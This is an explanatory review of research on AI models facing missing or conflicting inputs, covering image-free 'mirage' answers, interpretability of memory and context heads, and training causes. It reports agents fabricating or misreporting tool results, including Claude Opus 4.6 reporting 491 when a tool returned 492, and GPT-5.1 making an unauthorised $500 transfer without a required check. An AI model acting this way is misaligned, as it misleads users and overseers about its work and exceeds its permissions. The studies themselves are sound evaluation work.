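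| Test | Random guessing (%) | GPT-5.1 (%) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (%) | Gemini 3 Pro (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 20 | 44 / 62 | 45 / 64 | 32 / 69 |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 20 | 44 / 66 | 49 / 66 | 38 / 78 |
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | 25 | 48 / 76 | 50 / 68 | 45 / 81 |

Asadi and colleagues report that accuracy without images always exceeded the gain from adding them. Two of Gemini 3 Pro's results do not fit this, since the images more than doubled its accuracy on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM. Part of the accuracy without images is also due to chance. On VQA-RAD, a radiology test with yes/no answers, a model that scored 75% with the images could still score about 50%, two-thirds as much, by guessing at random.

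The prompts misled the models by referring to an image or video that was missing, and most pushed them to answer by requiring them to select exactly one option. High scores therefore show how much the text reveals about the correct answers, and are not evidence that the models chose to hide a missing image.

The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small text-only model, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large test about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On questions not used in training, it beat every leading vision model they tested and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. The questions evidently contain clues to their answers, which the small model could learn in training. Its score therefore reveals a flaw in the test but doesn't show whether other models use the X-rays.

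### Telling the model to guess

Asadi and colleagues then added a line to the prompt telling GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and instructing it to take its best guess and give its reason. Accuracy fell on all three tests in the table. On MMMU-Pro, the model scored higher without the added line in 23 subject categories, lower in 5 and the same in 2.

The researchers suggest that the model can exploit hidden patterns in the questions when it behaves as though it has an image, but reasons more cautiously from the obvious clues when it treats the image as missing. If so, test designers who look for badly written questions by asking a model to guess the answers will miss some.

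The gap between the two instructions does not prove this explanation. With the added line, the model was told that the image was missing and asked for a guess and a reason, and any of these changes could have lowered the score. For example, the word "guess" might lead the model to put in less effort. Testing each change separately and testing more than one model would help. A higher score without the added line also does not show that the model formed an internal picture.

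### Traces of mirages inside models

In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of mirages in the internal activity of two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They asked each question with and without its image. They labelled the answer given with the image "mirage-like" if the model gave the same answer in similar words without it, and "non-mirage-like" if the model reported, when the image was missing, that it could not see one. They also reworded each question four times to find cases where a small change in wording changed the label.

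They then trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to predict the label while the image was present. Basic probes trained on the matched wordings were right 57 to 75% of the time, where chance is 50%. A classifier given only the text of the answers scored 45 to 67%. Probes that used the difference in activity with and without the image reached 71 to 97%, but this is partly expected because the labels also came from comparing the runs with and without the image.

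Ben-Levi and colleagues propose two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers from clues in the text, while in the other it represents a false image internally and answers from that. Their probes generally worked best on VQA-RAD, where the questions offer few clues. GPT-5-mini classified 98% of the VQA-RAD questions with mirage-like answers as needing the image, compared with 58% and 50% in the other two tests.

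The researchers present this as a hypothesis. They did not alter the internal activity to see whether the answers changed, and sorting the questions by whether a person would need the image did not make the probes more accurate. The guessing experiment also provides little evidence because it left out VQA-RAD, the test on which false internal images seem most likely.

### Failed tool calls that look successful

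An input is also missing when an agent calls a tool and gets nothing usable back. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to look up values such as bank balances and blood test results in fictional company systems. They forced it to call the tool and made every call fail. The model could not know the value from training or obtain it by retrying, so the honest answer was to report the failure. The researchers counted an answer as dishonest if it gave a value without a warning, or if it blamed a made-up restriction such as a lack of permission.

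The table shows the results when the prompt told the model to base its answer on the value the tool returned. Each row covers 86 cases.

| What the tool returned | Status shown | Dishonest answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | OK | 45.3 |
| Corrupted text | OK | 23.3 |
| Outdated information or an unavailable value | OK | 18.6 |
| Data without the requested field | OK | 14.0 |
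| Empty result | OK | 8.1 |
| Result cut off before the value | OK | 3.5 |
| Server error | Error | 0.0 |
| Timeout | Error | 0.0 |

The overall rate was 14.1%. It was 10.2% under a neutral prompt that gave no instruction about the tool's output, and 24.7% under the standard prompt of CrewAI, a framework for building agents. The researchers tested the CrewAI prompt with a slightly different procedure.

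A false success status misled the model and had a much larger effect than the wording of the prompt, though the prompts also pushed it to answer. Sethi and colleagues checked nine agent frameworks and found that none specified what the model should do when a tool fails. There is little evidence that the model knowingly invented answers. An answer could be labeled "dishonest" whether or not the model knew it was wrong, and the category includes answers that merely repeat the damaged text, such as a balance of "#Zx!!". Counting those answers may help explain the high rates of dishonesty for redacted and corrupted values.

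### Giving the model a way to report failure

A short addition to the prompt cut the rate from 14.1% to 0.9%. It required the model to write "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before answering, and to choose FAILED if the tool had not returned a usable value. Out of 688 answers, 92 improved and one got worse.

Other instructions helped less. Asking the model to check the tool's output, without naming a failure state, cut the rate to 6.5%. Replacing the instruction to rely on the tool with one to check its output cut the rate to 4.5%. Sethi and colleagues conclude that the named failure state makes the difference because it gives the model an accepted alternative to answering. But the successful addition also lists signs of failure, including empty results, redacted placeholders and unreadable text. These closely match the failures in the test, so the list may explain part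 of the reduction.

The same addition had a smaller effect on the frameworks' own prompts, reducing the rate from 28.3% to 6.1% for CrewAI and from 12.1% to 5.8% for smolagents. Because every tool call in the test failed, the results cannot show how often the addition would make a model reject good data.

### Partial results in longer tasks

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested tool failure in more realistic work. Agents used real files, databases and a local web server to complete 30 multi-step tasks, each with an alternative route to the answer. In 2,100 runs, each with one of nine faults, four agents reached the right answer 46% of the time, reported a failure or gave no result 37% of the time, and stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact 17% of the time. That last rate ranged from 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4 to 26% for Llama 3.1 8B.

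Both studies found that failures are most dangerous when they return something that looks usable. When Kaynar and colleagues varied only the content of a failed call's result, agents fabricated in 35% of runs with partial data, 20% with an empty result and 16% with an explicit refusal. Clear errors eliminated fabrication for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but not in this study. Its longer tasks gave agents more chances to go wrong, and it counted any wrong answer stated as fact as fabrication, which could include mistakes unrelated to the failed call.

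In one example, an agent reported total revenue of $32,000 when the correct figure was $48,750. It had correctly added up the rows it received without detecting that half were missing. This error is closer to accepting a plausible but wrong tool result than to inventing a number.

Two further results suggest that agents often fabricate without noticing that data is missing. Removing the agents' written reasoning raised the fabrication rate from 17% to 26%, as one would expect if reasoning helps agents notice faults. An instruction never to fabricate lowered the overall rate to 14% but did not help with partial data, where the rate was 38% without the instruction and 40% with it. An agent that has not noticed the missing rows would not know that the instruction applies.

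### Empty results and calls that never ran

An agent can also treat missing data as evidence that nothing is wrong. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) describes a factory agent that had to report on defects at a bonding station. The agent searched with an identifier it had made up, so it got no rows back, and it then reported that quality at the station was excellent.

Sometimes an input is missing because the tool never ran. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026), some models wrote a tool call and a final answer with the result they expected in the same reply, and the surrounding software accepted the answer before running the tool. This happened in 462 of the 469 runs in which proprietary models gave a wrong answer without an executed tool call. The software was partly responsible, since Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs with this set-up and 93.5% with its built-in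 format for tool calls.

### When a required tool is missing

In *AGENTABSTAIN*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested what agents do when they lack a tool altogether. They built pairs of tasks that differ in one detail, so that the agent should complete one version and decline the other. An agent passes a pair only if it handles both versions correctly. In one of the eight categories, the researchers removed a tool that the task required. The 17 models passed 67% of these pairs on average, the best result for any category. Scores ranged from 38% for GPT-4o to 97% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

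The agent can see its list of tools from the start, which may explain why the category was the easiest. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined every impossible task whose feasible version they had completed.

Elsewhere in the test, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 acknowledged that a verification tool was missing but made an unauthorised $500 transfer anyway. They skipped the check but did not invent a result for it.

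## What happens inside a model when memory and input disagree?

In most of the cases researchers have traced, the model encodes the observation but then gives a different answer. Researchers can often recover the right answer from the middle of the network even when the model goes on to give the usual one. There are exceptions. Blur can prevent the model from encoding part of the evidence, and even on clear pictures, some errors may begin with a detail the model never encoded. The evidence is against a simple division of the network into parts for memory and parts for input, though almost all of this work used small open models.

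### How researchers look inside a model

A language model processes text in a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. It keeps a long list of numbers for each token, called the token's state, and every layer adds to those numbers. Attention heads in each layer copy information from the states of earlier tokens into the state of the current one. Feed-forward networks in each layer work on each token's state separately, and researchers think they hold many of the facts learned in training. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's state into a score for every possible next token. Information can therefore affect the answer only if it reaches that state.

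Researchers can train a probe to read information from a model's internal states, such as the number of legs in a picture. Ben-Levi and colleagues did this for mirages. An attribution graph shows how internal features (patterns of activity that researchers have matched to concepts) raised or lowered the score of a particular output. Researchers also intervene directly by removing an attention head's contribution, or replacing a state with one from another run, and checking whether the answer changes.

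### A tool returned 492 and the model reported 491

Automated tests of Claude Opus 4.6 showed that it sometimes misreported surprising tool results, usually by replacing them with what it expected. Anthropic traced one example in the model's system card (2026), the safety report released with it. A tool returned 492 as the answer to a maths problem whose correct answer was 491. As in the faulty thermometer example, Claude reported the correct value, 491, as if the tool had returned it.

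An initial analysis found features related to bugs and deception, so Anthropic investigated whether Claude had intended to deceive. The attribution graph pointed instead to an answer Claude had already computed while reading the question, before it called the tool. A feature for "ends in 91" was active during that earlier computation. When Claude wrote its report, attention to the tool result raised the score of 492, but attention to the earlier computation raised the score of 491 more.

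The observation had therefore entered the model, but a result that Claude had worked out from the prompt, rather than a fact stored in its weights, overrode it. So an agent can form a strong expectation about something it has never seen before.

Features linked to deception became active only after Claude had written the false number. Anthropic also used an activation oracle, a version of the model fine-tuned to describe internal states in words. For the token after "491", the oracle's description included "The assistant is about to complete a deceptive response." When Anthropic had Claude continue the conversation as the user, Claude wrote replies such as "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?"

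Anthropic concluded that Claude gave the wrong report because it attended to its earlier computation, and that it then recognised the discrepancy and interpreted its own behaviour as misleading or even deceptive. The company had no evidence that this would lead to other forms of deception, but called the possibility a theoretical concern.

The timing is evidence against a plan to deceive, because signs of a plan should appear before the false statement. It does not rule one out, because researchers can only look for features they have already found and labelled, and the graph covers a single episode. The later activity still matters because a model that represents its report as false one token after writing it has the information it needs to correct it.

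### Heads that favour memory or context

Earlier research on text looked for the parts of a model that determine whether it gives a remembered answer or one from the context. *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu et al., 2023) introduced the false-capital prompts that Fouilhé and colleagues later tried on 31 models. Yu and colleagues measured how much each of the 384 attention heads in Pythia-1.4B raised the score of the remembered capital relative to the false one, then strengthened or weakened individual heads.

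One head had a large effect. When the researchers reversed its contribution by multiplying its output by −0.7, the share of answers that followed the false sentence rose from 26% to 86.2%, and the share of remembered answers fell from 43% to 4%. Pushing the model towards memory was harder. Strengthening the same head raised the share of remembered answers only to 50%.

This head mainly promoted geographical words and was not a general switch between memory and context. When Yu and colleagues applied the same setting to a dataset with many other kinds of fact, such as which company developed a product, the model gave fewer answers from memory, fewer from the context and more invalid ones.

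Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, traced the process from start to finish in two older models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. They disabled parts of each model, or blocked attention to particular words, and measured how the probability of the answer changed. With a prompt stating that the capital of France is Rome, the process has three stages:

1. Early feed-forward layers add information to the states of words such as "France".
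2. Attention heads carry the question to the final position, first the relation ("capital") and then the subject ("France").
3. In later layers, some heads bring the remembered answer "Paris" to the final position, and others copy "Rome" from the false sentence.

Jin and colleagues call the two kinds of attention head in the last stage memory heads and context heads, and they locate the conflict where the two kinds' contributions meet. Across eight models, removing context heads raised the average share of remembered answers from 49.7% to 93.7%, and removing memory heads raised the average share of context answers from 50.3% to 88.8%. Because removing a head adds no information, the answers that appeared afterward must already have been available inside the model. This is good evidence that information from the source the model didn't follow had still entered its computation.

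Another of their results bears on the confirmation bias that Xie and colleagues reported, in which models kept a remembered answer when the context also supported it. Given one true sentence and one false one, GPT-2 XL gave the remembered answer 97.6% of the time. But it copied that answer from the true sentence and no longer recalled it from the country's name. An answer that matches a model's memory may therefore have come from the context, although memory may still have influenced which sentence GPT-2 XL copied.

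Fouilhé and colleagues looked for the layer where the answer is settled in their 31 models by converting the state at each layer into next-token scores, as if that layer were the last. In every model family, the scores for the remembered and false capitals separated clearly only in the second half of the network. This method can miss an earlier preference if the model represents it in a form that the final step cannot convert into scores.

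### Losing a passage after reading it

In those prompts, the false answer is only a few words away from the question. *ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) studied longer answers that Llama 2 7B Chat wrote from retrieved documents. People had marked which answers contradicted the documents or went beyond them.

The researchers gave each answer two kinds of score. One compared the answer with the parts of the document that an attention head focused on most. The other measured how much a feed-forward layer changed the model's next-token predictions, a rough sign of how much stored knowledge the layer added. Faulty answers scored lower than sound ones on use of the document for 1,006 of the model's 1,024 heads. Faulty answers also scored higher on stored knowledge, especially in the later layers. The heads most closely linked to errors tended to be copying heads, which carry words from the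 context forward so the model can repeat them.

Sun, Zang and colleagues conclude that copying heads sometimes miss the relevant text, but that more often the model attends to it and then loses the information while generating its answer. Late feed-forward layers also add too much stored knowledge. To test this, the researchers added noise to the attention of the copying heads and amplified the feed-forward layers they suspected. Both changes made sound answers much less likely than the same changes to other heads and layers did.

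The first score is partly circular, because an answer that departs from a document will resemble it less regardless of what the heads did. The interventions show that this kind of damage can spoil a good answer, but not that it caused the original errors. Some of those errors were unsupported additions, so only part of the study concerns prior override.

### Heads that switch roles

An account based on memory heads and context heads assumes that each head keeps its role. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, tested this assumption in Gemma 2B with two kinds of false context, a single sentence and a fluent passage. They picked the four heads whose removal most raised the probability of the context's answer after a false sentence, then removed the same heads after a false passage.

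| Head removed | Change in probability of the context's answer, false sentence (points) | Change in probability of the context's answer, false passage (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 0 | +18 | +4 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +16 | +8 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +13 | −17 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +11 | −13 |

All four heads suppressed the context's answer after a false sentence, but two of them supported it after a false passage.

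The effects of removing several heads were not additive. After a false passage, the model gave the true answer a probability of only 3%. Removing the most effective head raised this to 12%, and removing the best three raised it to 24%, but removing the best ten raised it to only 14%.

Li and colleagues attribute both results to how layers build on one another. A head works on whatever the earlier layers pass to it, so a new context or a change to an earlier head can alter what it does. They call this a superposition of memory and context, and argue that ordinary training encourages heads that serve both. Jeripity Venkata makes a milder version of the point, treating a head's label as its main function but not its only one.

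This weakens any account in which fixed parts of the network handle memory and input. A "memory head" is one that favoured memory on the prompts the researchers tried. There is still evidence that the model contains both answers, because that evidence does not depend on the heads keeping the same roles.

### Following the evidence from a picture

Pictures make it possible to test more closely whether a model takes in what it is shown, because researchers can change one object and follow the effect. Vankadaru and DuTell used pictures containing an unexpected object, such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder instead of a parrot. They ran each model on the original picture and replaced some of its internal states with states from a greyscale copy, which contains weaker evidence for the eagle. If this lowered the model's preference for "eagle" as much as the greyscale picture did, the evidence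 had been in the states they replaced.

In the early layers, the evidence was in the states that represent the image, and in the late layers it was at the final position, where the model produces its answer. The changeover came between 53% and 74% of the way through the network in all eleven models. Only its depth is informative, because the image enters at one position and the answer comes out at another, so a changeover has to happen somewhere.

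The researchers then removed the 20 attention heads that most raised the score of the image's answer. In seven of eight types of model, 4 to 25% of the answers that had followed the image switched to the prior. Tripling the heads' strength instead switched answers back to the image, but only in 12 to 33% of the cases where the prior had overridden it. Other parts of the network must therefore also have a large effect on the answer.

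A model can fail to take in the evidence in an image, or it can take in the evidence and still answer from its prior. Changing the image quality separates these two failures. When Vankadaru and DuTell heavily blurred a whole picture and then restored only the unexpected object, the share of answers that followed the image rose by 10 to 35 points, because the blur had kept evidence out of the model. Sharpening the object in a clear picture did not help, because the model already had the evidence and its prior overrode it.

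Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, looked for the true count inside two Qwen2.5-VL models that had wrongly given the usual count on VLMBias, the test with the five-legged animals. They trained a separate probe on each layer to predict the count. In 49.8% of these errors by the 3-billion-parameter model, and 62.5% by the 7-billion-parameter model, a probe with over 90% accuracy gave the true count a probability above 50% at some middle layer, before the usual count replaced it. In the remaining errors, the models may never have encoded the true count in a usable form, or the probes may have missed it.

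Zhou and colleagues also measured how far an edit to the picture moved the answer. They used 197 pairs of ordinary and edited pictures. The smaller model answered 138 of the ordinary ones correctly but only 6 of the edited ones. For each pair, they copied the model's state at the final position from the run on the edited picture into the run on the ordinary picture, one layer at a time. Copying the state in the middle layers hardly changed the scores. About three-quarters of the way through the network, the average shift towards the edited count jumped from 0.067 to 0.223, almost entirely in one layer's attention step. By the last layer it was 0.301.

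Replacing the state at the last layer replaces the model's whole output, so 0.301 is the full average effect of editing the picture. The edit should have reversed the answer, but because the scores are natural logarithms of odds, up to a constant, this shift raised the odds of the correct, edited count against the usual one by only about 35%.

When a model answers from memory, removing some of its attention heads can also uncover the answer from the image. Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, showed five models objects in unusual colours, such as a blue strawberry, and asked what colour each object usually is. They removed the 2.5 to 4.8% of attention heads that most affected the choice between the two colours. These heads were mostly in the second half of the network. The answer changed from the remembered colour to the visible one in 68 to 96% of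 cases. When the question was about the colour in the picture, removing the same heads changed only 0.8 to 7.5% of answers.

Lietzow and colleagues conclude that these models report what is in the picture by default, and that a few heads have to add the remembered answer. But "red" was the correct answer to their question about strawberries in general, and they kept only the pictures for which a model correctly answered both that question and the one about the picture. The heads were therefore helping the model follow the prompt, and it is unclear whether the same heads are responsible when a model wrongly gives the usual answer to a question about the picture.

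### Correct counts that do not reach the answer

A model can fail to report what it has encoded even when no remembered answer competes with it. In *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026) showed four open models pictures of one to nine objects on a white background, which have no usual count for a model to remember. They trained some probes to predict the true count from the model's state at the final position, and others to predict the count the model was about to give.

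All but the simplest type of probe scored above 80% on F1, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Probes could read the true count in earlier layers, while the model's own answer was clearest near the last layer. The two sets of probes also used different directions, meaning different patterns across the numbers in a state. El-Shangiti and colleagues infer that the models represent the true count in a form that has little influence on what they write. The difference in directions is hard to interpret by itself, because two probes trained on the same target might also use different directions.

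A stronger test is steering, which means adding a chosen direction to a model's internal state as it runs. Steering InternVL2-1B away from the count it had given and towards the true one raised its accuracy from about 27% to 46% on the pictures with the most varied objects. The gains were smaller on the other sets of pictures. Steering in random directions did not help, and steering too strongly made the answers worse.

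The experiment shows that these directions can change the answer, but the researchers had to know the true count to choose the direction, so they were in effect supplying the answer in a form the model could use. The experiment does not show that the model normally uses the count the probes found, and the procedure could not correct a deployed model because nobody would have counted the objects in advance.

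### Why a successful probe does not prove use

A probe learns from labelled examples, so it can find information that the model itself never uses. In the same way, a good enough classifier could work out the number of legs in a photograph from its pixels, even though the camera never computed that number. A vision encoder passes on a lot of detail, and some of it may remain in later layers without affecting any answer.

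A probe can also succeed for the wrong reason. Suppose every edited mammal in a set of pictures has five legs. A probe could get the right answer by combining "mammal" with "looks edited", even if nothing inside the model represented the number five. Testing the probe on new pictures from the same set would not expose the mistake. A simple probe is less likely to do the counting itself, but it can still learn this shortcut.

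To show that a model uses a piece of information, researchers have to change that information inside the model and check the effect on its answer. If the model relies on the information, the answer should change in the expected way, and by more than it does after a random change of the same size. A failed intervention is less informative, because the researchers may have edited the wrong layer or only one of several copies.

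### Correct beliefs and wrong moves

An agent's output is an action, and the action may not fit what the agent has correctly represented. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, had GPT-OSS-20B find its way through a small maze presented as text. At every step the agent could see the whole maze, and it had to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. The researchers defined the gap as

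belief–action gap = expected value of the best action given the belief − expected value of the action taken

Suppose an agent believes there is an 80% chance that it is in cell A and a 20% chance that it is in cell B. Moving right is worth 5 points from A and 1 from B, while moving up is worth 2 from either. Moving right therefore has an expected value of 4.2, so an agent that moves up has a belief–action gap of 2.2. Knowing its position for certain would have added only another 0.2 on average, because it could then have moved up when in B. Most of the loss comes from failing to act on the belief rather than from uncertainty about position.

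Okcu and colleagues estimated the agent's beliefs with probes and inferred its values from its moves. Over 3,194 steps, they compared the moves it made when forced to act before reasoning with the moves it chose after reasoning.

| Average loss | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief–action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Loss from uncertainty about the maze | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Total | 0.681 | 0.582 |

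Reasoning brought the agent's moves closer to its estimated beliefs, even though those beliefs became less precise. The sizes of these changes are uncertain because the inferred values predicted only 29% of unseen moves before reasoning and 45% after, with four moves to choose from. The researchers also fitted the values separately for the two stages, so part of the change may come from the fitting rather than the agent.

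In three of the individual cases that are easier to interpret, the agent walked into a wall even though it correctly answered that the way was blocked when researchers asked it separately. This differs from belief inertia, in which the agent's belief is itself wrong. However, the correct answer does not prove that the agent was using that fact when it chose its move.

The agent also changed its preferred move without any visible change in what it believed about the maze. The researchers stopped its reasoning at many points and asked it for a move and six reports about the maze. Its preferred move changed 682 times, but the accuracy of its reports changed in only 14 of those cases. In 66 of the 161 changes from a good move to a worse one, all six reports were correct before and after.

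Okcu and colleagues added a sentence to the agent's written reasoning saying that its second-choice move was correct. The agent switched to that move every time its original preference had a probability below 70%, and 62.5% of the time when the probability was at least 95%. A neutral sentence changed the move in fewer than 10% of cases.

Editing the agent's internal states had much less effect. The researchers chose states from which a probe could predict how settled the agent was on a move, and added a direction associated with a different move. The agent switched to the intended move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as with a random direction. Replacing all the states for the last twelve tokens of reasoning with those from another decision redirected the agent in at most 20.8% of cases. The edits could not reliably control what the agent did, but this does not show that it ignores the information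 in those states.

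## Why does training produce this, and do larger models do better?

Models learn to expect the usual answer because it is usually right, and ordinary training gives them little reason to check for exceptions. The best experimental evidence for a specific cause comes from instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to follow requests. Small open models relied less on documents after being tuned on examples they could answer from memory. Larger models usually make fewer errors overall, but comparisons within a model family do not show that size alone makes a model better or worse at following an observation that contradicts its prior.

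### Prediction rewards the usual answer

Suppose a model is trained on a thousand captions that give the number of a dog's legs, with "four" in 999 of them and "five" in one. The loss for each caption is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct word. A model that splits its probability evenly between the two words has an average loss of 0.693. If it instead always gives "four" a probability of 99.9% and "five" 0.1%, the average loss falls to 0.008, even if it ignores the rest of the caption. A model that also used every clue to the fifth leg could reduce the loss to zero. Learning the prior therefore provides about 99% of the possible improvement, leaving about 1% to be gained by learning to recognize the exception.

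This explains why models acquire strong priors early and may be slow to learn when to set them aside, but not why a model would override a clear statement, since a perfect predictor would use the statement.

If the explanation is right, models should resist contrary evidence more when a fact appeared more often in their training data. Jeripity Venkata found this pattern in all five models that had already committed to an answer. Each one-unit rise in the logarithm of a subject's popularity went with 31 to 40% lower odds of following the false sentence. This evidence is only correlational because the study did not control how often each fact appeared in training.

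### Learning from text before pictures

Vision-language models usually start as language models and train on far more text than captioned pictures. *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025) tested what text alone contributes by training five language models, with 340 million to 13 billion parameters, on up to 100 billion tokens of web text. Once the models could take images, larger models and those trained on more text generally gave better answers. Text evidently teaches models useful expectations about the visual world, but the experiment did not test whether those expectations override what a picture shows.

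In *When Words Speak Louder than Images*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied errors that begin with the text. They gave five models pictures and captions with a missing word. One caption leaves out the name of the game that some women are playing on a beach. The likely guess is volleyball, but the picture shows the women playing soccer and the men playing volleyball. All five models were less likely to answer correctly when they more strongly preferred the guess made from the caption alone.

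Fang and colleagues also asked four of the models simpler questions about the cases where the picture had not corrected a wrong guess. The models recognised what the picture showed, such as women playing soccer, in 64 to 93% of these cases, but correctly rejected the false alternative, such as volleyball, in only 16 to 30%. They rejected the alternative in 53 to 61% of the cases where the picture had corrected the guess.

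These results link expectations learned from text to visual errors, but the evidence that an imbalance between text and images in the training data causes those errors is weak. A direct test would be to train otherwise identical models on different proportions of text and images, then compare how they do on pictures that contradict common expectations.

### Instruction tuning can reduce the use of context

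After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further on instructions paired with good responses. Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024), in *Context-Parametric Inversion*, found that this training can improve a model's use of context and then reverse the improvement, even though many of the examples include a document or table. They tuned Llama 2 7B, Pythia 6.9B and Mistral 7B on three common datasets and repeatedly tested the models on inputs that contradicted what they had learned. With one dataset, the share of Llama's answers that followed the context rose from 30% to 60%, then fell to about 35%. Its scores on standard tests kept rising long after the fall began.

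To find the cause, the researchers removed different examples from a dataset called Alpaca and tuned Llama again:

- They removed the 5% of examples that named countries or capitals, then tested the model on false capitals. Its use of context still fell, so newly memorised capitals were not the cause.
- They kept only the examples that came with some input text, about 30% of the total. Use of context still fell.
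- They removed the quarter of examples whose responses the model could best predict without the input text. This time, use of context barely fell.

Some training examples require the context, such as ranking players from a table of scores. Others can also be answered from memory, such as naming the country Lionel Messi plays for when given an overview of his career. Goyal and colleagues argue that examples of the first kind have the largest penalties at first, so they push the model towards the context. Once the model handles them well, most of the remaining improvement comes from the second kind, which pushes the model back towards memory. The researchers proved that this reversal occurs in a simplified one-layer model under certain assumptions.

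This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the training data and the outcome changed. However, tuning undid most of Llama's earlier gain but still left the model slightly above where it had started.

Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Rewired or Gated?*, compared three newer models before and after instruction tuning. They gave each model a false fact, either in one short sentence or in a longer, coherent passage. The table shows how often the models followed it.

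| Model | Short sentence, before tuning (%) | Short sentence, after tuning (%) | Passage, before tuning (%) | Passage, after tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.5 | 26.3 | 98.3 | 95.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 64.5 | 22.0 | 100 | 87.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 87.0 | 36.9 | 99.7 | 99.2 |

The tuned models were much less likely to accept a bare assertion but still followed a coherent passage nearly every time. Since the assertions were false and unsupported, rejecting them more often may be an improvement. Mostly the same attention heads resolved the conflict before and after tuning, so tuning seems to change how strongly existing parts of the model act rather than add new ones.

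*On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-Tuning* offers an alternative explanation for the loss. It reports that tuned models use context less well when the prompt is in the chat format, which marks who wrote each part, and links this to a learned bias between the roles. An earlier version of the paper (2024) found that few examples in three tuning datasets depended on the user's text, which could teach a model to give that text less weight. In both explanations, the loss comes from the tuning data, and both could be right.

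Other work suggests that tuning data can make models rely either more or less on context relative to stored knowledge. According to *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, models tuned on examples with supporting text rely more on what they are given and less on what they have stored. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) found the same trade-off in Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. More context in the tuning examples raised accuracy when the context at test time was right, but generally lowered it when the context was wrong or missing.

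### Training on one document per question

Another explanation is that training often scores only the final answer, so an agent that recalls the right answer without opening the file gets the same reward as one that reads the file carefully.

In *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to answer questions about scientific papers. One was on-policy distillation, in which the small model writes its own responses and a larger model guides it at every token. To test the trained models, they edited one fact in each paper so that it supported a different answer. The last column of the table covers only questions the model had answered correctly from the original paper.

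| Training | Correct on original paper (%) | Correct on edited paper (%) | Kept the original answer after the edit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 49.0 | 44.5 | 20.1 |
| Correct answers only | 50.2 | 43.8 | 23.7 |
| Larger model's reasoning, if its answer was right | 51.4 | 42.3 | 29.6 |
| On-policy distillation | 52.4 | 39.2 | 35.8 |

Models that did better on the original papers did worse on the edited ones. When the evidence was missing, distillation also reduced how often the model said it could not answer, from 22.0% to 14.4%. Distillation made the model more likely to keep the original answer, by about 5 points on the quarter of questions where it had favoured that answer least beforehand and by 20 points where it had favoured it most.

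Training on answers alone did the least damage, so scoring only the answer cannot be the whole explanation. All three methods paired each question with a single paper. Xu and colleagues point out that a model that reads the paper and one that ignores it can then behave identically on every training example. Guidance on each token does not fix this if it never distinguishes between the two models. The argument resembles Zhang and Li's proof that it is impossible to tell from a single run whether an agent depends on its data.

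The study did not use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and training strengthens those that earn a reward. It therefore does not show how much rewards based only on the final answer contribute to the problem. OpenAI reduced invented answers by rewarding GPT-5 for admitting that an image was missing, which suggests that the choice of reward matters.

### The Inverse Scaling Prize

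Researchers had worried about strong priors in larger models well before these experiments. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a public contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. The contest drew 99 entries and awarded 11 third prizes but no higher ones, partly because many entries did not convincingly show that the failure would matter in practice.

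The organisers attributed four of the winning tasks to a "strong prior", meaning that larger models relied more on what they had learned and less on the prompt. One of the four concerns malicious instructions hidden in text, which is a different problem. The other three are:

- Memo Trap, which asks for a new ending to a famous saying.
- Resisting Correction, which asks the model to repeat a sentence exactly, including a mistake such as "prios" for "priors".
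- Redefine, which gives a familiar symbol a new meaning. If π is now 462, its first digit is 4.

One Memo Trap prompt asks for a quote that ends in the word "heavy", then supplies the opening, "Absence makes the heart grow". The scoring program compares the probabilities the model gives to "heavy" and "fonder". If the model gives "heavy" 2% and "fonder" 6%, the memorized ending is three times as likely and the model gets the question wrong. Random guessing would score 50%, and people agreed with the intended answer on every example the organisers checked.

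In most model families, accuracy on Memo Trap fell steadily with size. GPT-4 scored below chance and below every GPT-3 model. On Redefine, the largest model in every family did worse than the smallest. Larger models also did worse on Resisting Correction, although in some families the largest ones recovered part of the loss. The decline was steeper in two families that developers had tuned to be helpful or follow instructions, even though the task only required following an instruction.

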